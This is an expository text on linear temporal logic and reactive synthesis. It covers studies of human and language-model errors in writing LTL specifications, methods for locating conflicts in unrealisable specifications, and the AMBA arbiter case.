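At a research colloquium, a roboticist gave an introduction to LTL that contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Two people who were there then helped to start a study of how well people understand the language, which Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues describe in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). In a first round, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for each other, and the researchers used the ones that caused the most disagreement to design a survey. Three further groups then took versions of it: 57 students, 29 researchers who had already worked with LTL, and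 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. They translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. The table gives the share of wrong translations:

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud (2022) | 24% | 47% |

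Writing a formula was about twice as error-prone as reading one. Most of the researchers worked in formal methods, at least in part, and they still got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong.

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out a G. One question asked for a formula about a red light that, every time it is on, goes off one step later and comes back on one step after that. A correct answer is

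G (red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)).

Without the G, the formula restricts only the first three steps, and only if the light is on at the first. A controller synthesised from it could keep the light off for one step and then leave it on forever. Similarly, r1 → F g1 requires an arbiter to answer client 1 only if the request comes at the first step.

A subtler mistake concerns F. The participants had to express that the red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. Twelve of the 57 students, three of the 11 and two formal methods researchers made a mistake of this kind:

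F (red ∧ X G ¬red).

Suppose the light is on at steps 1 and 3 and off at all other steps. The formula is true, because F can refer to step 3, after which the light stays off. People who write this formula seem to expect F to pick out the first step at which the light is on. To get that meaning, they have to say that the light is off until then:

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

Greenman and colleagues found the same mistake in a published robotics paper. Their own paper mistakenly describes (G red) U ¬red as unsatisfiable. By the usual definition of U, the formula is true whenever the light is off at the first step.

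The participants had no tool to show them example traces, and the questions had no practical context, so engineers may do better on a real project. But a model checker can't detect a misunderstanding that went into both the formula and the controller.

Training seems to help a good deal. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 further answers, many of them about the version of LTL for finite traces. Students on a course about synthesis and planning got 21 per cent of the formulas wrong in one year and 25 per cent in the next. The first group had earlier answered 92 per cent of the survey questions on ordinary LTL correctly. Students who had only read a textbook chapter got 66 per cent of the formulas wrong, and after a lecture they still got 63 per cent wrong, although the questions were harder. Attendees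 of a specialist symposium got 34 per cent wrong, but they had no lesson beforehand on how the finite version differs, so this figure doesn't mean that they understand LTL less well than the trained students.

### Leaving the translation to a language model

A designer might instead describe the system in English and have a language model write the formula. *Natural Synthesis* tests this on the 57 families of specifications from the synthesis competition, each with its parameter at the largest value. The researchers wrote an English description of each one by hand. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the descriptions into the competition's specification format, with up to three attempts to get the syntax right. An automatic tool then had 30 minutes to determine whether the result was equivalent to the original specification, which served as the reference. These are the averages over three runs:

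| Outcome | Specifications, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 9.3 |
| Proved inequivalent | 8.7 |
| Syntax still wrong after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Equivalence check timed out | 26.3 |

The check gave a result for only 18 specifications, and about half of those were equivalent. If we count the syntax errors as failures, the true success rate could be anywhere from 16 to 62 per cent. Not all the inequivalent translations are mistakes, because an English description can have several reasonable readings. A translation may also be stricter than the reference, in which case any circuit that satisfies it is still correct.

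Gemini then wrote a circuit from each of its own formulas, and a model checker compared the circuit with both the generated formula and the reference. On average 33.7 circuits satisfied the generated formula, 30.0 satisfied the reference, and 25.7 satisfied both. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Satisfies the reference | Not shown to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the generated formula | 25.7 | 8.0 |
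| Not shown to satisfy it | 4.3 | 19.0 |

*Natural Synthesis* concludes that changes of meaning in translation are not a dominant problem. This is reasonable as a judgement of the language model, but a designer who starts from an English description has no reference to check against. They would see 33.7 verified circuits and could not tell the 8.0 in the upper right corner from the rest. Some of those eight may be correct circuits whose check against the reference timed out. The others correctly implement a formula with the wrong meaning, and further checking against that formula would not reveal the error.

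The 4.3 circuits in the lower left corner have a different explanation, at least in part. Gemini wrote each circuit from its first version of the formula, including any syntax errors, because repairing the syntax sometimes changed the meaning. The model checker can't parse a formula with syntax errors, so it used the repaired version. A circuit could therefore be right while the formula used to check it was wrong.

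Gemini also wrote circuits directly from the English descriptions. Of these, 31.7 satisfied the reference and 30.7 satisfied the formula generated in the other experiment. Here the circuit and the formula are separate readings of the same description, so a disagreement between them can expose a mistake in either, as it can with a handwritten program. Agreement is weaker evidence than if two people had done the work, because a language model may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice.

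### Why the reported success rates differ so much

Other results from 2025 and 2026 range from 28 to 97 per cent, largely because the researchers asked for different things. At the top, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that 94.5 to 96.7 per cent of its system's formulas exactly matched the expected ones on three academic benchmarks. These benchmarks use short, regular formulas in which placeholders such as "p" stand for the actual events. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that systems that had looked reliable depended on someone putting in the placeholders correctly beforehand. Its own benchmark has only 43 basic sentence and formula patterns.

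*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) presents a more varied test of 1,475 formulas. A program generated random formulas and turned each into English by fixed rules, and three language models then paraphrased the English. A translation back into a formula counts as correct if it is logically equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 69.0 per cent correct when the prompt included a few examples, and GPT-5.5 reached 66.8 per cent. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested, but the length of the English sentence made little difference.

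Random formulas are probably stranger than the requirements that engineers write, which makes this test harder than real work. But it is easier in one respect, because the sentences contain placeholders. When Bayat and colleagues used instructions to a robot about coloured regions instead, Claude's success rate was 48.4 per cent.

Some of the errors in such tests come from unclear English. Bayat and colleagues inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, and rewrote 29 per cent of all paraphrases. This raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points. A person describing a system in their own words can be just as unclear, and in practice nobody has an original formula to check the translation against.

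In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), where the formulas also have to fit a given context, 93.7 per cent of the system's output had correct syntax but only 27.8 per cent had the right meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) shows a similar gap for a small model, Mistral-7B. Forcing the model to follow the grammar and giving it relevant examples raised the share of valid formulas from 10 to 93 per cent, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7 to 40 per cent. A parser can detect bad syntax so that the formula can be generated again, but no program can detect a wrong meaning from the formula alone.

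Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from real software documents, ranging from a simple implication to three they classed as very hard, and had six models translate each one five times. Newcomb and Ochoa judged the 450 formulas by hand, using their own translations only as a guide because a requirement in ordinary English often has several correct formalisations. They conclude that general-purpose models are becoming viable assistants for partly automated work. But judging formulas this way requires being able to read LTL, which many users can't.

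A tool can at least show the user what the formula means. In Bayat and colleagues' tool, a rule-based program translates the generated formula back into English, and the user must confirm the sentence before synthesis begins. This check is more independent than an explanation from the language model that wrote the formula, which may describe the intended meaning instead of the actual one. Reading the sentence is also easier for the user than writing a formula.

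The user can still misread the sentence. The rules translate p U q as "p holds until q holds", and half of the 57 students in Greenman's study thought a formula of this kind was true even if q never holds. It would help to show users example traces, such as one where p holds forever and q never does, and ask whether the system may behave like that. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many translation errors their users catch.

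### Finding the conflict in an unrealisable specification

When a specification demands too much, the synthesis tool can help to locate the problem. The arbiter with the prohibition on unrequested grants has five requirements:

- M: the arbiter never grants both clients at once.
- R1 and R2: every request by client 1 (or client 2) eventually gets a grant.
- P1 and P2: client 1 (or client 2) gets a grant only while it is requesting.

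Together they are unrealisable. An unrealisable core is a set of requirements that is unrealisable but becomes realisable if any one of them is removed. A tool can find one by leaving out each requirement in turn and testing the rest. If the rest are still unrealisable, the tool discards that requirement for good. Otherwise, it puts the requirement back. Removing a requirement can never make a realisable specification unrealisable, so one pass through the list is enough.

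For the arbiter, leaving out M makes the rest realisable, because the arbiter can then grant every request at once. Leaving out R1 or R2 also makes the rest realisable, because the arbiter can then ignore one client. Leaving out P1 does not, so the tool discards it and is left with the core M, R1, R2 and P2. The core shows that one prohibition is enough to cause the conflict. An engineer might have guessed that it needs both, since the obvious bad case is two clients that each request once and then fall silent.

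To see why, the engineer can play against the counterstrategy. The tool controls the clients, and the engineer chooses the grants. At the first step both clients request. The engineer grants client 2, because P2 rules out serving it later if it stops requesting, whereas client 1 can wait. But client 2 requests again at the second and third steps. The engineer eventually has to grant client 1. Client 2 then stops requesting, so its last request can never be granted. After a few attempts the engineer will notice that the tool always wins by making client 2 withdraw a request before the arbiter has answered it.

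A tool can also suggest what to assume. Moarref's algorithm, which repaired the specification of the vehicle at the intersection, describes the environment's behaviour in a counterstrategy with formulas of a few fixed shapes. One shape is "at some step ψ holds, and at the next step ψ′ holds". The lost game against client 2 fits it, with r2 ∧ ¬g2 as ψ and ¬r2 as ψ′. To rule out this behaviour, the engineer can assume the negation:

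G ((r2 ∧ ¬g2) → X r2).

This is the assumption that client 2 keeps asking until it gets a grant. It makes the core realisable, but once P1 is back in the specification, client 1 can defeat the arbiter in the same way. The engineer needs a second round, which produces the matching assumption for client 1.

Other formulas fit the lost game equally well, such as "client 2 requests at some step". Negating this formula gives the assumption G ¬r2, which means that client 2 never requests anything. The core is certainly realisable under this assumption, and the environment can enforce it, so the enforceability test from the previous section would not reject it, even though it is useless for an arbiter with two clients. The tool can work out which assumptions would be sufficient, but only someone who knows the clients can say which are true. If neither client is sure to persist, the engineer has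 to weaken a requirement instead.

### Giving up as little as possible

An engineer who has to drop requirements will want to keep as many as possible. A set of requirements is maximal if it is realisable and adding any other requirement would make it unrealisable. The arbiter has four maximal sets:

| Requirements kept | What the engineer gives up |
|---|---|
| R1, R2, P1, P2 | mutual exclusion |
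| M, R2, P1, P2 | answers to client 1 |
| M, R1, P1, P2 | answers to client 2 |
| M, R1, R2 | both prohibitions on unrequested grants |

The last set is the smallest and probably the one most engineers would choose, so counting requirements is a poor way to select among the sets.

Finding maximal sets by testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 requirements have about a million subsets. Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Property Synthesis*, avoid this for goals on finite traces, where the agent stops once it has achieved what it can. Their algorithm runs one automaton for each goal side by side and works with pairs (s, C), where s is a combined state of the automata and C is a set of goals:

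1. It marks every pair (s, C) for which all the goals in C are already satisfied in s.
2. It marks (s, C) if the agent has an action in s that leads to a marked pair with the same C, whatever the environment does.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no new pairs.

The algorithm marks a pair of a state and a set of goals exactly when the set is achievable from that state. If a set is achievable, so are all its subsets, which lets the algorithm represent exponentially many sets compactly. The algorithm was up to a hundred times faster than testing the sets separately. The same computation provides a strategy for each achievable set.

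The home robot's battery can power either dinner alone or both the dishes and the laundry, so the algorithm would return these as two maximal sets. The owner could then choose dinner without inventing a points system that might rank the tasks wrongly.

Some goals can't be guaranteed at the start but become achievable later. Suppose a robot should visit rooms A and B, and somebody will lock one of them before it arrives. The robot can't guarantee a visit to either particular room, so at the start the only achievable set of goals is the empty one. Once the robot knows which room is locked, it can guarantee a visit to the other. The algorithm computes the achievable sets for every state, so the robot can look them up again at that point.

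A best-effort strategy does this more generally. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds against all the same environments and at least one more. Such a strategy exists for every LTL goal, including goals that the agent can't enforce. After each history, if the agent can enforce the goal from there, it follows a winning strategy. If it can't, but some continuation would still satisfy the goal, it picks one and follows it until the environment departs from it, then picks another. If no continuation satisfies the goal, the agent can take any action.

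With all five requirements and no assumptions about the clients, an arbiter that never grants anything is not best-effort, because it succeeds only if nobody makes a request. The arbiter with the priority rule also succeeds in that case, as well as whenever the clients keep asking until they get a grant. It is best-effort because, at every point, the clients can still behave in a way that lets it succeed.

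However, an arbiter that grants requests only at every thousandth step also qualifies. Some possible clients wait for slow service, but if any of them gets a grant before step 1,000, they all make one more request at the same time and then stop. The slow arbiter succeeds with these clients and the one with the priority rule fails, so the priority rule is not an improvement by the definition. No engineer would expect such clients, but the definition takes them into account. Best effort rules out giving up while success is still possible, but an engineer who wants prompt service has to specify it separately or state which clients are likely.

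### Does synthesis only move the difficulty?

Critics of synthesis object that it only moves the programming into the specification. Instead of the arbiter, the engineer has to write formulas that are just as hard to get right, in a language fewer people know. The error rates for LTL make this plausible, although none of these studies asked people to write both a formula and a program for the same requirement. *Natural Synthesis* made a similar comparison with a language model. Gemini produced 31.7 correct circuits working directly from the descriptions and 30.0 when it wrote a formula first, so writing the formula did not make the task easier.

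Roderick Bloem and his co-authors first reported on the arbiter for the AMBA bus in 2007. It is a good test of the objection because somebody had to turn a document that ARM had written for engineers into formulas. As *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) explains, a master can request a single transfer, a burst of a fixed number of transfers, or a burst of unspecified length. The specification has to model all three, as well as mutual exclusion and the answers to requests.

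Part of this work was effectively programming. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) describes an arbiter whose specification includes how it operates. The arbiter works in two main phases, and a signal called "decide" is on while it chooses the next master. GR(1) adds work because users have to write small automata by hand where LTL would allow a short formula. The specification also needed debugging, as programs do, and researchers were still publishing revisions in 2016.

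But the synthesis tool did solve part of the problem. According to *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*, the standard doesn't specify how the arbiter chooses among masters that want the bus at the same time. The engineers only required the arbiter to serve every master that keeps requesting, and the algorithm produced an arbiter that serves them in rotation. It also had to make this rotation work with every combination of bursts and locks. A programmer can easily overlook a case when coordinating many simple requirements, but the formulas state each requirement separately and leave the coordination to the algorithm.

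The specification also exposed some decisions that a programmer might have made without noticing. Under the requirement just mentioned, known as weak fairness, a master that keeps withdrawing its request and asking again may never get the bus. A handwritten arbiter also handles such a master one way or another, though perhaps only because of the order in which the programmer wrote the cases. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* calls weak fairness one possible way to formalise the service that masters should receive. A stronger requirement would serve every master that asks infinitely often, but GR(1) can't express this for several masters separately.

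The objection is right that somebody still has to work out what the standard requires, and for AMBA this took considerable skill. But it is wrong that nothing is gained, because a synthesis tool can report conflicting requirements before anyone has designed an arbiter. Chip designers who prefer a smaller, handwritten circuit can still use the tool to find such conflicts, and then check their own arbiter against the debugged specification.
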